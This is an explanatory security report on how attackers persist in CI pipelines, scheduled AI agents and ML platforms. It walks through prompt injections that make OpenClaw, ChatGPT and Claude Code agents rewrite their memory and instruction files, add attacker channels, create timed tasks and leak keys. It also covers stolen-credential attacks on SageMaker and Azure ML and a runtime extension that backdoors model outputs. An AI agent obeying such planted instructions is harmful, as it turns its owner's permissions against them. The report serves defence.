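Several of GitHub's changes in 2026, including the read-only cache, restrict what outsiders can do through a pull request. In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard action that downloads a repository's code so that, by default, it blocks the most common ways of fetching an outsider's unreviewed code into a workflow with access to secrets. GitHub later applied the change to older versions of the action. Projects that follow a general version label received it automatically, but those that pin the action to an exact commit keep the old behaviour until somebody updates the pin.

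Another default concerns pull_request_target, the trigger that makes such workflows dangerous. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, explains that GitHub added it in 2020 so that maintainers could automatically label and comment on outsiders' pull requests. The trigger gives the workflow access to secrets and a token that can write to the repository. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set December 2 as the date for blocking it by default in public repositories, a month later than first planned. Projects that need the trigger can allow it again, and it stays available in private repositories.

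Stolen tokens need a different defence. Since 28 July, GitHub has held workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them. The hold is automatic but covers only public repositories on GitHub's own site (GitHub, 2026). Every Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked in public repositories was still waiting for approval. In private repositories, the same workflow ran and the attackers took the secrets. GhostAction and wfx-loot also ran in public repositories months after the hold began, so GitHub evidently doesn't recognise every malicious workflow.

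Other protections work only if an organisation turns them on. Anyone who can write to a repository can normally start its workflows, but GitHub's execution protections let administrators limit this to chosen people and events. Lockfiles record the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, so GitHub runs that commit even if someone later moves the version tag. A lockfile made before March would have kept a pipeline from running the malicious Trivy action after the attackers moved its tags. But GitHub (2026) cautions that lockfiles don't show whether the recorded code is safe.

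After a theft, members of GitHub enterprise accounts can now revoke all their own credentials in one action (GitHub, 2026). This would make it harder to overlook a token, as Cline did on npm, but it doesn't delete a planted workflow. In November, GitHub began a public preview of scanning workflow logs for secrets (GitHub, 2026), but the scan starts only when a run has finished. Gheist's operators usually downloaded and deleted their logs within seconds, and the encoding that defeated the masking may also defeat the scan.

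InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that GitHub applies only the moderate changes automatically and leaves the strongest optional. Houwing's history of GitHub's defaults suggests that this is to avoid breaking existing workflows. When GitHub made the standard workflow token read-only in 2023, it limited the change to new organisations and repositories because existing workflows might have depended on the wider permissions.

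### What an owner's token still allows

GitHub's restrictions on outsiders don't stop an attacker who has an owner's token, because GitHub treats the attacker as the owner. A rule that limits who can start workflows normally allows the owner. A lockfile covers actions that a workflow fetches from elsewhere, but not commands written in the workflow itself. In a private repository, GitHub doesn't hold the run for approval, so a planted workflow can start immediately.

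An owner can also change many of the rules. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions on the release repository. The wfx-loot attackers instead forged the test results that a project required before accepting a change.

Replacing stored cloud keys with short-lived ones gives only partial protection. When Gheist's operators created a branch, they also triggered some of the victims' own workflows, which obtained temporary access to Amazon's cloud without the attackers needing to steal a permanent key. A company can limit the damage by letting a cloud role accept requests only from named branches. Its cloud logs can also reveal the attack, because they record workflows signing in from branches that nobody on the team created.

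A stolen token alone can't approve a run that GitHub has held, because approval requires a logged-in web session. However, an infostealer on the owner's computer may have copied that session too. npm's optional staged publishing similarly holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, which the release workflow never has. Companies with an enterprise account can also set execution rules for all their organisations at the enterprise level, and the owner of a single organisation should not be able to switch them off.

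## AI agents that wake on a timer: injected instructions that return

An AI agent acts with its owner's permissions, so an attacker who can influence the agent doesn't need to steal the owner's token. The agents at Cline and OpenAI started when somebody opened an issue. Many personal agents also start on a timer and keep notes between runs. If an outsider's text gets into the notes or the schedule, the agent can act on it again long after the original email or web page is gone.

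### What happens when the timer fires

The unauthorised Cline release installed OpenClaw on users' machines. OpenClaw is a personal agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. It runs on its owner's computer, takes requests through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can read email, browse the web and run commands. A program called the gateway runs all the time and connects the chat services to a language model. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the gateway stores scheduled jobs in a database, so they survive a restart.

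When a job is due, the gateway starts a session with the model. Nothing carries over from earlier sessions, so OpenClaw sends the model the request along with several saved files containing the owner's preferences, standing instructions and notes. During the job, the model may read new messages or use the owner's Gmail and Stripe accounts. It can also rewrite the saved files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) identifies this ability to rewrite them as the weak point, because later sessions load whatever an earlier one wrote.

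The email provider's morning agent works in much the same way, so an injected instruction that it saves in its notes also returns in sessions that an engineer starts by hand. If the agent instead searches a larger store of notes, the instruction returns only when a search finds it. If the instruction makes the agent create a new scheduled job, that job keeps running after the engineers switch off the morning summary.

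### Two demonstrations from February 2026

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes an attack on HEARTBEAT.md, a list of tasks that the OpenClaw agent at the time carried out every 30 minutes by default. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and asked OpenClaw to summarise it. Without asking the user for approval, the model downloaded and ran a script that added lines to HEARTBEAT.md.

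From then on, the agent visited the researchers' server every half-hour and carried out any orders it found there. One order made it send the researchers the file where OpenClaw kept the owner's keys in plain text. The web page had to work only once, and the researchers used the owner's existing timer instead of creating one, just as LiteLLM's October attacker relied on existing programs that start Python.

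Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a longer attack on an employee's OpenClaw agent, which was connected to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The researchers wrote a document with ordinary business text at the top and an injection further down. When the agent processed the document, it added the researchers' Telegram bot as a chat channel. They could then give the agent orders as if they were its owner.

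The researchers told the agent to create a scheduled task in Windows that changed SOUL.md every two minutes. This file describes the agent's character and limits, and OpenClaw loads it in every interaction. The added text sent the agent to an outside address for further instructions. Removing the Telegram channel didn't end the attack. Restoring a clean SOUL.md would have helped for two minutes at most, and deleting OpenClaw's own scheduled jobs would not have removed the task, because Windows ran it. Finally, the researchers had the agent install Sliver, a remote-control program that runs separately from OpenClaw.

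Both teams attacked their own installations and neither gives a success rate, so their results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work. MITRE (2026) reviewed several OpenClaw attacks that month, including HiddenLayer's. In another, one click on a malicious link could compromise the owner's computer, and the attacker could then turn off OpenClaw's requests for confirmation. OpenClaw's developers quickly patched a one-click flaw, but McCauley and colleagues found that about a third of the OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet were running versions older than the patch.

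### Malicious add-ons in the public catalogue

Real attackers used ClawHub, OpenClaw's public catalogue of skills. A skill is a downloadable add-on that gives the agent instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular task. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could publish one. McCauley and colleagues report several malicious skills containing instructions for OpenClaw to install Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords and other private data from Macs.

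VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, analysed a skill called better-polymarket that opened a reverse shell on the owner's computer. The shell could keep running after the agent had finished its task and closed, but only while its process and network connection lasted, so restarting the computer would have ended it.

Another campaign lasted longer because it used the agent's own files. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk documented malicious ClawHub skills that altered SOUL.md and MEMORY.md. This is the clearest case of real attackers using the kind of persistence that HiddenLayer and Zenity Labs demonstrated. Finding a skill in the catalogue does not show how many people installed it.

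ClawHub now screens new skills. According to OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, and ClawHub scans each skill's code for known patterns of abuse. A language model and VirusTotal can also review the skill if the operator has set them up. The developers still rate malicious skills as a critical risk, partly because an installed skill runs with the agent's privileges.

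Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, created a similar risk without any installation. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents in early February, and McCauley and colleagues warned that an injection in a popular post could reach "potentially millions of bots". That is an upper limit, because Moltbook couldn't verify that its accounts belonged to agents, and not every agent would read the post or follow its instructions. The attack was hypothetical, but Moltbook's database was in fact open to anyone and contained agents' secret keys, so an outsider could have posted as any of them.

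### What OpenClaw's developers changed

One early fix concerned the agent's ability to change OpenClaw's settings. A guard was supposed to stop the model from changing settings that affect security, but it relied on a list that the developers updated by hand. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* reports that the list had fallen behind as the software grew. It also reports that in versions before 2026.4.20, a model following injected instructions could permanently change security settings, including the sandbox rules, if it had access to the owner's settings tool.

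The developers also restricted access to the schedule. In May, OpenClaw stored the jobs in an ordinary file on disk, according to its *Scheduled tasks*. By June, editing that file no longer changed active jobs, according to OpenClaw's documentation, so changes had to go through the gateway. In July, every change to the schedule required administrator rights, according to OpenClaw's *Cron*. OpenClaw also allowed only the owner to use the scheduling tool through chat.

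These rules stop a stranger in a group chat from asking for a new job, but they protect less against injection, because the malicious text often arrives in a session the owner started. Under OpenClaw's current rules, described in *Manage automations*, users without administrator rights can now create personal jobs. For administrators, the gateway grants authority when a turn begins, and each operation uses a grant that expires after 60 seconds. The short expiry makes a stolen grant less useful. But if the model reads a malicious page during an administrator's turn and obeys it, the request for a new job has the administrator's authority.

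In November 2026 the developers retired HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw no longer reads the file when it runs, so an attacker gains nothing by creating it again. Each timed check is now an ordinary job that the owner can see, edit or delete. This closes the route that HiddenLayer used, but the upgrade can preserve an earlier attack. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that the upgrade tool copies supported contents of the old file into the new jobs. The tool checks whether it can convert the text, but this doesn't reveal who wrote it, so an owner should read every converted job.

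Each job also has its own notes, which the agent can change during a run and receives again in the next run. An injection can still persist in those notes, although access to one job's notes doesn't extend to other jobs.

OpenClaw accepts vulnerability reports about prompt injection only if the attack also gets past another security boundary, so an owner can't assume that every way of planting an instruction will lead to a security advisory and a patch.

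### Hosted memory: ChatGPT and after

The problem is older than OpenClaw. ChatGPT can save details about a user as memories and apply them in later conversations. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page or document could make ChatGPT save an instruction as a memory. From then on, the ChatGPT app for Mac sent the user's messages and the model's replies to a server that Rehberger controlled, even in new conversations. He called the attack SpAIware. OpenAI blocked this way of sending out data, but outside text could still create memories.

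*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists SpAIware among the attacks that reach an agent's memory through ordinary use. Some earlier research assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly, which is much harder on a hosted service.

ChatGPT has offered scheduled tasks since January 2025. These run without the user, whereas Rehberger's SpAIware attack waited for the user to type something. That makes unwanted memories a greater concern, but it doesn't show that SpAIware would work through a scheduled task. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from agents that store their memory in files, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, and may not apply to ChatGPT.

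Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run on a timer and has persistent memory. Anthropic suggests using a weekly routine to look for outdated documentation and a separate one to review each new pull request, whose text may come from an outsider. Gadgil and colleagues describe an attack that Cisco demonstrated on Claude Code's memory. A malicious npm package changed both the memory file shared by all of a user's projects and a command that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes survived restarts. Anthropic blocked this method in version 2.1.50.

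### How often an injected instruction survives

An injected instruction affects a later session only if the agent saves it, the later session loads it, and the model follows it. Xie and colleagues measured each of these steps in 486 cases with five models, running every case three times. They gave an OpenClaw-like agent a malicious request, ended the session, deleted the conversation, and started a new session with a harmless task.

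On average, the agents saved 77 per cent of the injected instructions and later loaded 86 per cent of those. Of the loaded instructions, 65 per cent changed the result. Overall, 41.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. The agents always loaded instructions saved in files that open with every session, but found only about half of those saved in a memory they had to search. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded in 74 per cent of cases, attempts to change the agent's actions in 36 per cent, and attempts to change its preferences in 7 per cent.

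Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, looked more closely at what happens after an agent saves an instruction. They ran 3,456 trials on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, a note told the agent to name the attacker's company as the recipient of expense payments. The researchers removed the note and later asked for an ordinary expense summary. The agent's summary still named the attacker's company.

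When an agent had saved an instruction from outside content, it followed that instruction in 59 to 76 per cent of later sessions, depending on the combination of agent and model. In 56 per cent, it also completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour, so an owner who checked only whether the work was finished would have noticed nothing. The effect faded slowly in a separate test with Claude Code, where four unrelated sessions reduced the rate from 70 to 60 per cent with GPT-5 and from 62.5 to 50 per cent with Gemini.

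These figures don't show how often an agent would save an instruction it came across by chance. The first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a new working rule, and the researchers tried once more if the agent didn't save the rule.

Gadgil and colleagues found that saving the injected instructions was the harder step. In early tests, they could not easily get outside text to overwrite the instruction files of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so they planted the rules themselves and ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack. Claude Opus 4.7 never obeyed a rule to expose the user's private login key, but it installed a package with known vulnerabilities in nine of ten trials.

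Opus also left most of the malicious rules in place. Across the experiments that repeated one attack, 97 per cent of the rules remained at the end. In one case Opus recognised a planted rule, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking is sensible when the user is at the keyboard, but nobody answers during an unattended timed run, and the next run may use a cheaper model. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the rule about the login key in eight trials out of ten.

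### Five defences against memory attacks

In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared scheduled tasks with tasks that a user started, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60 trials of each kind. They hid attacks in emails, chat posts, a developer forum and a marketplace listing. Some attacks were meant to make OpenClaw secretly copy later messages to the attacker, and others to send it to the wrong source of information.

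| Defence | What it does | Successful attacks in user-started tasks, out of 60 | Successful attacks in scheduled tasks, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50 | 47 |
| Watcher | Monitors what the agent writes to memory | 42 | 40 |
| ClawGuard | Checks actions before they run | 35 | 37 |
| MELON | Repeats the task with the user's request masked | 54 | 43 |
| PrivSep | Divides privileges between agents | 31 | 29 |
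| ZoneClaw | Separates outside claims from trusted instructions | 0 | 0 |

Without a defence, scheduled tasks were about as vulnerable as user-started ones. The agent also saved the attacker's text much more readily than in the early tests by Gadgil and colleagues. One likely reason is that the text looked like a routine update worth remembering, such as a new address for copies. The two teams also tested different agents.

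ZoneClaw, the researchers' own defence, lets the agent remember an outside claim but not act on it. One process reads outside content and files what it finds in an untrusted area. A second compares each claim with information the attacker can't edit and determines whether to trust it. The processes that plan and carry out tasks never read the untrusted area. Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 in 480 trials, while the agent still completed 458 of the tasks. Two attacks designed to defeat ZoneClaw failed in all 30 trials.

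That is the strongest result of any defence here, although ZoneClaw's designers ran the tests. Their prototype separates the processes by giving each one different text and tools, without relying on the operating system's permissions. The result therefore doesn't show that ZoneClaw would contain a malicious script already running on the owner's computer, as in HiddenLayer's attack.

Xie and colleagues tested four filters that look for prompt injection. The best caught only 15 per cent of the attacks when they first arrived and 36 per cent when they returned in a later session.

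Using a stronger model helps more. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a contest with 272,000 attacks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 secretly carried out the harmful action in 0.5 per cent of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5 per cent. But a timed agent gives an attacker many attempts. If it reads a new malicious message every half-hour, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of working, there is about a 21 per cent chance that at least one works within a day. According to the same page, attackers who adapt to a defence have succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

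### Controls on schedules, files and credentials

Requiring a person to approve each new schedule would block the most direct attack, in which injected text makes the agent create a job. OpenClaw's agent is supposed to describe the job in plain words and wait for the owner to agree. But OpenClaw calls this "model guidance", so this step depends on the same model that the injection targets. A gateway check that showed the owner the exact task outside the conversation would be more reliable.

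That check would have missed both February demonstrations. HiddenLayer's script changed the task list of an existing timer, and Zenity Labs created its timer in Windows. Approval therefore has to cover both changes to existing jobs and any commands the agent runs on the computer. OpenClaw also enables new jobs immediately. Its developers argue that nobody would notice a disabled job that never ran, whereas an active job that fails alerts its owner. This reasoning works for ordinary reminders, but a malicious job may run successfully and never trigger an alert.

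Read-only instruction files would have stopped the changes to HEARTBEAT.md and SOUL.md, provided that the agent couldn't remove the protection. An agent running under its owner's account can usually remove it. McCauley and colleagues recommend a restriction that the agent can't bypass and that requires the owner to approve changes to instructions and tools. Approving each of these changes makes the agent less convenient to use. The agent's notes must stay writable for it to learn anything, so they need separate protection, such as ZoneClaw's.

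Expiry dates limit the damage from a forgotten job, but a job that runs every half-hour and expires after a week still runs 336 times. Notes are harder to expire because an injection can renew itself. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an injection that made the agent save it repeatedly. In a memory that keeps only recent text, new text replaced ordinary injections, but this one always remained. Memories that summarise past events were more resistant, and the attack's success rate fell to about 3 to 15 per cent. An expiry date should count from when the text first arrived, and only a person should be able to extend it.

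Separate credentials for each task limit what an injected instruction can do, but don't remove it. The email provider could split its morning agent in two. One part would write the summary, using a token that can only read logs. The other would propose code changes without seeing the raw log text. OpenClaw recommends a similar arrangement, in which a restricted agent reads untrusted content and passes a summary to the main one. The summary can still contain an injection, so the main agent's permissions matter too.

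The separation also fails if one task can read another's credentials from disk. OpenClaw can run commands in a sandbox to prevent this, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether the sandbox is on by default. The threat model describes it as the default, while the page on prompt injection says that the owner must turn it on. The owner's token on LiteLLM's agent platform is an example of a credential that could be exposed.

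A log of who created each task helps an owner find unfamiliar jobs. OpenClaw records a job's owner and creator, keeps a history of its runs and logs administrators' changes. Jobs can keep running after someone deletes the conversation that created them, so the owner may have these records but not the conversation needed to understand them. If an injection makes the owner's agent create a job, the log can also mislead by correctly naming the owner, who never asked for it. To find the real source, the owner would also need a record of which emails, pages and files the agent had read before it created the job.

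*ClawKeeper* (2026), the project behind the Watcher defence, sets up a daily job in which OpenClaw inspects its own security. An instruction that runs every half-hour can run 48 times between inspections. If the agent loads the attacker's instructions before an inspection, they can also influence what it reports. A separate program that compares the instruction files and schedules with an approved copy would be harder to manipulate, as long as the agent can't change the program or the copy.

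## Cloud training platforms, model registries and inference software

The email provider in the spam-filter example owns its GPU servers, but many companies rent theirs through a managed platform, such as Amazon SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML) or Google's Vertex AI, which also supplies notebooks, file storage and a model registry. Others run open-source tools themselves, such as MLflow, which tracks and registers models, or Kubeflow, which runs machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. On all of these, one login often gives access to several stages of the pipeline, so an attacker who steals it can choose which of them to persist in.

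### What one stolen identity can change

Suppose the email provider moves its spam filter to SageMaker. Its engineers write the training code in a notebook, a document that mixes text with code they can run on a rented machine. Each night, the platform starts a training job from a saved definition, which specifies the container image, the code and the role (the set of permissions the job can use). The job saves the finished model in S3, Amazon's file storage. The deployment program then reads an entry in the registry to find which version to fetch.

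An attacker who can edit a job's definition needs to replace the code or the container image only once. The platform then runs the altered job every night under the job's own role, so cancelling the stolen identity doesn't stop the job.

SageMaker lets engineers attach a start-up script, called a lifecycle configuration, to a notebook machine, usually to install packages. The security company Elastic warns in *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content* that these scripts run as root and can give an attacker persistent code execution. If an engineer deletes malware from the machine but not from the script, the script can reinstall it the next time the machine starts.

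Deployment relies on the registry because, as JFrog explains, it is a company's authoritative record of its models. A registry entry usually points to a model stored elsewhere. In SageMaker, Azure ML and MLflow, it points to a training run whose files are in separate storage (Hawkins, 2025, talk, *Becoming the Trainer*). Anyone who can write to that storage can replace the model file without changing the registry entry, which keeps its version number and any approval. The deployment program then loads the attacker's file.

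### IBM X-Force's two studies

X-Force Red is an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with their permission. Its first study, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025), covered Azure ML, Vertex AI and a smaller platform, BigML. The attacks all began with stolen credentials and did not depend on a flaw in the platform.

For Azure ML, the testers used device-code phishing, which tricks someone into approving the attacker's login on Microsoft's real login page. This gave them a data scientist's access token, which they used to download models. Blocking device-code logins for staff who don't need them would have stopped this attack at the first step.

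The BigML attack began with an API key left in a public code repository and used it to copy private training data. BigML's API keys never expire, but customers can create keys that can access only certain resources. A key without access to the private datasets would have prevented this theft.

The Vertex AI attack started with malware on an employee's computer. The testers moved from there to a machine-learning engineer's workstation, copied Google Cloud tokens from it and exported every model the engineer could access. Withholding permission to export models would have blocked the last step. Hawkins and Thompson also recommend limiting each service account, an identity used by programs, to a specific pipeline.

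The first study's examples are mainly thefts, but it also covers using the same kind of access to poison training data. The second study, from June 2025, gives more attention to changing models and running code. Hawkins and colleagues carried out its attacks during authorised tests for clients. In the table, names beginning with "Amazon" are ready-made sets of permissions that Amazon offers customers.

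| Attack | Access the tester began with | Log entries that can reveal it | Narrowest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy models from MLflow | Azure ML login, then an MLflow password found in a notebook | Requests to search model versions and fetch artifacts | Keep the password out of the notebook |
| Change the code of a SageMaker training project | Azure DevOps token found on a file share | Changes in the code repository | Require review before a job runs new code |
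| Add a start-up script to a SageMaker notebook | AmazonSageMakerFullAccess | ListNotebookInstances, StopNotebookInstance, CreateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig, UpdateNotebookInstance, StartNotebookInstance | Withhold permission to create or attach start-up scripts |
| Copy a SageMaker model | AmazonSageMakerReadOnly and AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess | ListModels, DescribeModel, GetBucketVersioning, GetObject | Let only the deployment role read model files |
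| Replace a SageMaker model | AmazonSageMakerReadOnly and AmazonS3FullAccess | The same four, plus PutObject | Let only the training role write model files |
| Replace an Azure ML model | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Reads of the model and datastore records, plus GetBlob and PutBlob | Let only the training identity write model files |

The tester who replaced the SageMaker model had no permission to change anything in SageMaker, but could find the model with read access and replace it with write access to S3. A company that restricts SageMaker but gives its data scientists full access to S3 is therefore still exposed to this attack. In both replacement attacks, the model was a pickle file, and loading the doctored copy gave the tester a reverse shell on the machine that served the model.

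In the attack on the training project, the tester edited a file that defines how MLflow runs the project, then waited for the training environment to fetch and run the new version automatically. The tester could then read any passwords stored in environment variables on the training machine. Hawkins did not publish a detection rule for this attack. It would look like an ordinary job in SageMaker, so the repository's history is a better place to look for it.

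Hawkins's tool automates the start-up script attack that Or Azarzar demonstrated in 2021. It stops the notebook machine, attaches the script and starts the machine again. Hawkins describes full SageMaker access as the minimum for this, but a custom role that allowed only the five kinds of action in the log would probably be enough. Defenders should also watch for UpdateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig, which edits an existing script.

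Hawkins advises companies to shut down and start their rented machines on a schedule, which leaves an attacker fewer hours to use them. But if a malicious start-up script is already attached to a notebook, every scheduled start also runs the script.

The detection rules for SageMaker look for all the listed actions by one identity from one address within 24 hours. They depend on CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, which doesn't record reads and writes of individual S3 files unless the customer turns this on. By default, the log would therefore lack the PutObject entry that distinguishes replacing a model from looking at it. The rules can also flag legitimate work, because a data scientist who updates a model by hand produces the same entries as an attacker. If only the training role is supposed to write model files, though, any PutObject entry under a person's name deserves attention. MLflow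 also needs extra logging options before its server records enough detail.

### An integrity check with a readable key

Checking a model file before loading it would catch a simple replacement. Amazon's Python library for SageMaker had a check that used a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. An attacker without the key couldn't produce the right code for a different file.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government-backed vulnerability database, disclosed in February 2026 that the library exposed this key in the training job's description. Someone who could read the description and write to the job's output folder could upload a malicious file with a valid code, and the file would run the next time the job did. The access used in the IBM study to replace the SageMaker model includes both permissions. Versions 3.2.0 and 2.256.0 of the library fixed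 the flaw.

In May, Amazon announced two more flaws in the library's integrity checks, one of which again involved storing sensitive information unencrypted (AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026)). These are reports of vulnerabilities, not of attacks. In the February case, restricting who could write to the output folder would have protected even a company running the old library. Signing model files with a private key stored elsewhere would also avoid exposing the key to everyone who can read a job.

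### Cryptocurrency mining through Kubeflow

The attackers who reached Kubeflow in 2020 and 2021 got in through control panels that owners had opened to the internet, so they didn't need to steal an identity. Ray's job interface was exposed in the same way.

In April 2020, Microsoft noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of Kubernetes clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. The image contained XMRig, the cryptocurrency miner later used in the Ultralytics attack. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) explains that Kubeflow's dashboard was accessible only from inside the cluster by default. Some users had exposed it to the internet, probably because safer access required setting up a tunnel.

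An intruder on the dashboard could create a notebook from any container image, including a malicious one. They could also run code in an ordinary notebook and use its service account, which by default could start more containers in the same part of the cluster. Microsoft says the attackers used this account to deploy the miner. Requiring a login on the dashboard, or keeping it off the internet, would have blocked both routes. Removing the service account's permission to start containers would have blocked only the second.

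The attacks subsided after Microsoft's warning in June 2020 and resumed in May 2021, according to The Record (2021). *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) describes how the attackers now used the dashboard to create new machine-learning pipelines. The pipelines started at the same time on many clusters, which suggests that the attackers had compiled a list of targets. On each cluster, one container mined cryptocurrency on CPUs, another mined on GPUs, and a third collected information about the hardware.

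After the first campaign, Microsoft had advised companies to allow only trusted images. This policy would have stopped the 2020 miner but probably not the 2021 ones, because the new containers used genuine images from TensorFlow's official account. Weizman found that the attackers had started these images with a different command, although The Record describes the TensorFlow software as modified. An engineer therefore had to check what each container was running as well as where its image came from. Requiring a login on the dashboard would have stopped this campaign too.

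Deleting a pipeline's containers doesn't delete the saved pipeline, and anyone who can still open the dashboard can run it again. Weizman doesn't report that the attackers put their pipelines on a recurring schedule.

### Later attacks on Amazon accounts

In September 2023, the security company Sysdig reported a cryptocurrency mining operation it called AMBERSQUID, which used SageMaker and other Amazon services that attackers had rarely targeted. The operators created SageMaker notebooks with start-up scripts that launched miners, according to Candid.Technology. They wanted computing power, not the victims' models.

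Spreading the miners across several services helped the attackers stay below the limits at which Amazon asks customers to apply for more machines. It also made the clean-up harder, because engineers had to find and remove the miners in each service separately (SoS-VO, *New AMBERSQUID Cryptojacking Operation Targets Uncommon AWS Services*). The mining could cost a victim more than $10,000 a day (Brucato, 2023, *AWS's Hidden Threat*). Candid.Technology omits "a day" from this figure, which makes the damage look much smaller. An account-wide rule against creating resources in unused services and regions would have blocked much of the mining. A company that uses SageMaker could instead limit who may create notebooks.

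Another mining campaign began on 2 November 2025, again with stolen Amazon credentials (Choda, in *Amazon AWS Crypto-Mining Campaign 2025*). The attackers used Amazon's general computing services, not SageMaker. They created new users and protected their machines from being shut down, according to TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials*. They also set up auto-scaling groups, which replace a machine when someone deletes it. Revoking the original credential would not have removed the new users or the groups. The attackers could not have created either if that credential had lacked permission to create users and machines.

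In February 2026, Sysdig described an intruder who found working credentials in publicly readable S3 storage and used a language model to help with the attack. The intruder gained administrator access in under ten minutes (Underhill, 2026, *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*). The crucial step was changing the code of a function on Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small programs on demand. The intruder then used 19 identities, ran AI models at the victim's expense and started GPU machines for training. The narrowest control is to restrict lambda:UpdateFunctionCode, the permission to change a Lambda function's code, which few accounts need.

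These attackers mostly took computing power or access to AI models. The best-documented cases of replacing a company's registered model or altering its training job come from authorised tests such as IBM's. Such attacks may be rarer, but they are harder to notice because replacing a model doesn't add $10,000 to the company's bill.

### An attack that leaves the weights unchanged

A company that protects its jobs, notebooks and model files still has to trust the runtime, the software that loads and runs a model. Runtimes such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime and Nvidia's TensorRT accept third-party extensions, mainly so that models can run quickly on many kinds of hardware. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension and tested it on their own machines.

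In one threat model, the attacker publishes a package advertised as speeding up models, or compromises an existing one, and the victim installs it. The package runs with ordinary user permissions and doesn't open network connections or start other programs, because monitoring tools might detect that. The victim's model, training script and data can all be genuine.

In the version that attacks a finished model, the extension changes the model's answer just before the application receives it. A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest score. The extension checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, adds a number to the score of the attacker's chosen answer, leaving the other scores unchanged.

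Suppose the spam filter gives a message a score of 4 for "spam" and 1 for "genuine", or about a 5 per cent probability that it is genuine. The extension detects the attacker's odd phrase and adds 5 to the "genuine" score. That score is now 6, the probability rises to 88 per cent, and the message goes to the inbox. The model file hasn't changed, so its hash still matches the one in the registry. Retraining the filter, publishing a new version or replacing every token doesn't help, because the same extension will alter the next model's scores too.

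Rahaman and colleagues tested this on images, using visible patches as triggers. The attack succeeded in every case with ONNX Runtime and in 94.3 per cent of cases with TensorRT. They also tried two defences that look for backdoors by studying how a model responds to inputs. One caught fewer than 30 per cent of the triggered images, and the other did little better than guessing. These poor results are to be expected, because the model itself had no backdoor.

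The paper reports no measurable slowdown for several attacks carried out during training, but the ONNX Runtime attack on a finished model added about 2 to 5 milliseconds per image. If the spam filter had the same delay and scored 50,000 messages an hour one at a time, each hourly run would take 100 to 250 seconds longer. An engineer who compared run times before and after installing the extension could notice the difference.

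### The same extension during training

An extension can also interfere during training, which does change the model's weights. Rahaman and colleagues put a trigger and a faint noise pattern in a training image and gave it the wrong label. The extension detected the noise, removed it and inserted the image into the next 200 batches of training data. It also multiplied the gradient, which is used to adjust the weights, by five. Together, these steps gave the image roughly a thousand times its normal influence on training.

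On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, a backdoor using a single poisoned image and a simple visible trigger worked in 0.3 per cent of cases without the extension and 97.2 per cent with it. The paper's introduction reports over 97 per cent on all three datasets tested, but the detailed results for this trigger are 94.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 92.9 per cent on ImageNet. Two filters for poisoned training data missed the single image every time. Deleting the image and retraining would remove this backdoor, but the extension would still amplify the next poisoned image that reached the training data.

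In another test, the extension hid a model's training settings in its weights, and anyone who knew a shared secret could read them from the published model. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 57 runs.

### How far the results go, and what would stop the attack

An extension's access depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime's training software exposes the most, including weights and gradients. A TensorRT extension receives only the data for its own step of the calculation, so the TensorRT test used a separate detector to inspect each image before TensorRT ran. An attacker would also need to control that part of the application. Most of the attacks on finished models used small image classifiers, and they don't show how well an extension would recognise a phrase in an email.

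Five common malware scanners raised no meaningful alarm, but Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that no public scanning rules cover this kind of extension, so new rules might catch this one. A monitor that recorded timing and activity statistics for each layer of the model did no better than chance, though it had only 300 runs to learn from.

The narrowest check is on which extensions the runtime may load. The email provider could list the approved library files with their hashes, compare that list with the files on each mail server before every scoring run, and turn off extension features it doesn't use. This would stop an unapproved package, but not a malicious update that somebody had approved. Rahaman and colleagues agree that inspecting the runtime's files is still a workable defence when the weights are unchanged.

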